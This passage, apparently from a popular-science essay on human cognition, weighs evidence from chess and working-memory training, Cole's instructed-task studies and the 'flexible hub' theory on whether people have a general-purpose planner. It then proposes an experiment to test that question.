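The training experiments also didn't measure planning very directly. They mostly tested mathematics, reading, memory and intelligence, in typically developing pupils who had limited training. A child might learn from chess to consider an opponent's reply before moving, use this when arguing with a friend, and show no gain on any of the tests. Or the child might know a helpful principle but fail to think of it, as most of Gick and Holyoak's students did with the fortress story.

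The failure of working-memory training is more informative about shared resources. If the training had enlarged a store that all reasoning uses, reasoning should have improved along with memory. Only the memory tasks clearly improved, so the children probably learned techniques for those tasks. A shared store may still exist, but this kind of practice does not seem to enlarge it.

### A planner or an assembler?

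The idea of common elements applies to both the training experiments and the instructed tasks. In the study by Cole and colleagues, every new task consisted entirely of rules that people had practised, and they performed well. Chess and arithmetic share few parts, and transfer between them is close to nil. We would expect both results from a mind that quickly assembles specialised parts into new procedures.

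The psychologist Michael Cole and his collaborators have proposed something like this, called the "flexible hub" theory. As Neuroscience News describes it, a network of frontal and parietal regions, largely the same as the multiple-demand network, coordinates other, specialised networks. Learning a movement in response to a picture can then help with a new task that calls for the same movement in response to a sound.

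An assembler like this could itself be much like a general-purpose reasoner. Suppose one mechanism chose the parts of Benito's plan for housing 13 people, put them in order and revised the order when a landlord said no. That mechanism would be doing much of the planning, even if specialised mechanisms supplied every part. If a different mechanism chose the steps for each subject, there would be no general-purpose planner.

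The instructed tasks and monkey recordings mostly concern the parts and how brains select them, while the games concern choosing steps in one kind of problem. Together they make it likely that people can redirect at least some of their planning machinery to a new goal within seconds, but they do not show that the same machinery chooses the steps when the subject matter changes.

An experiment could get closer to this by giving people familiar parts without a procedure for combining them. After people had practised Cole's twelve rules, researchers could name only a result, such as a left index press for "grape" and "hammer", and ask for a combination of rules that would produce it. The same people could plan a route from familiar roads and a seating plan for guests whose quarrels they already knew. Researchers could train one group to choose the steps for one of these problems, while a comparison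 group spent the same time carrying out steps that someone else had chosen, and then see whether the first group did better on the other two.
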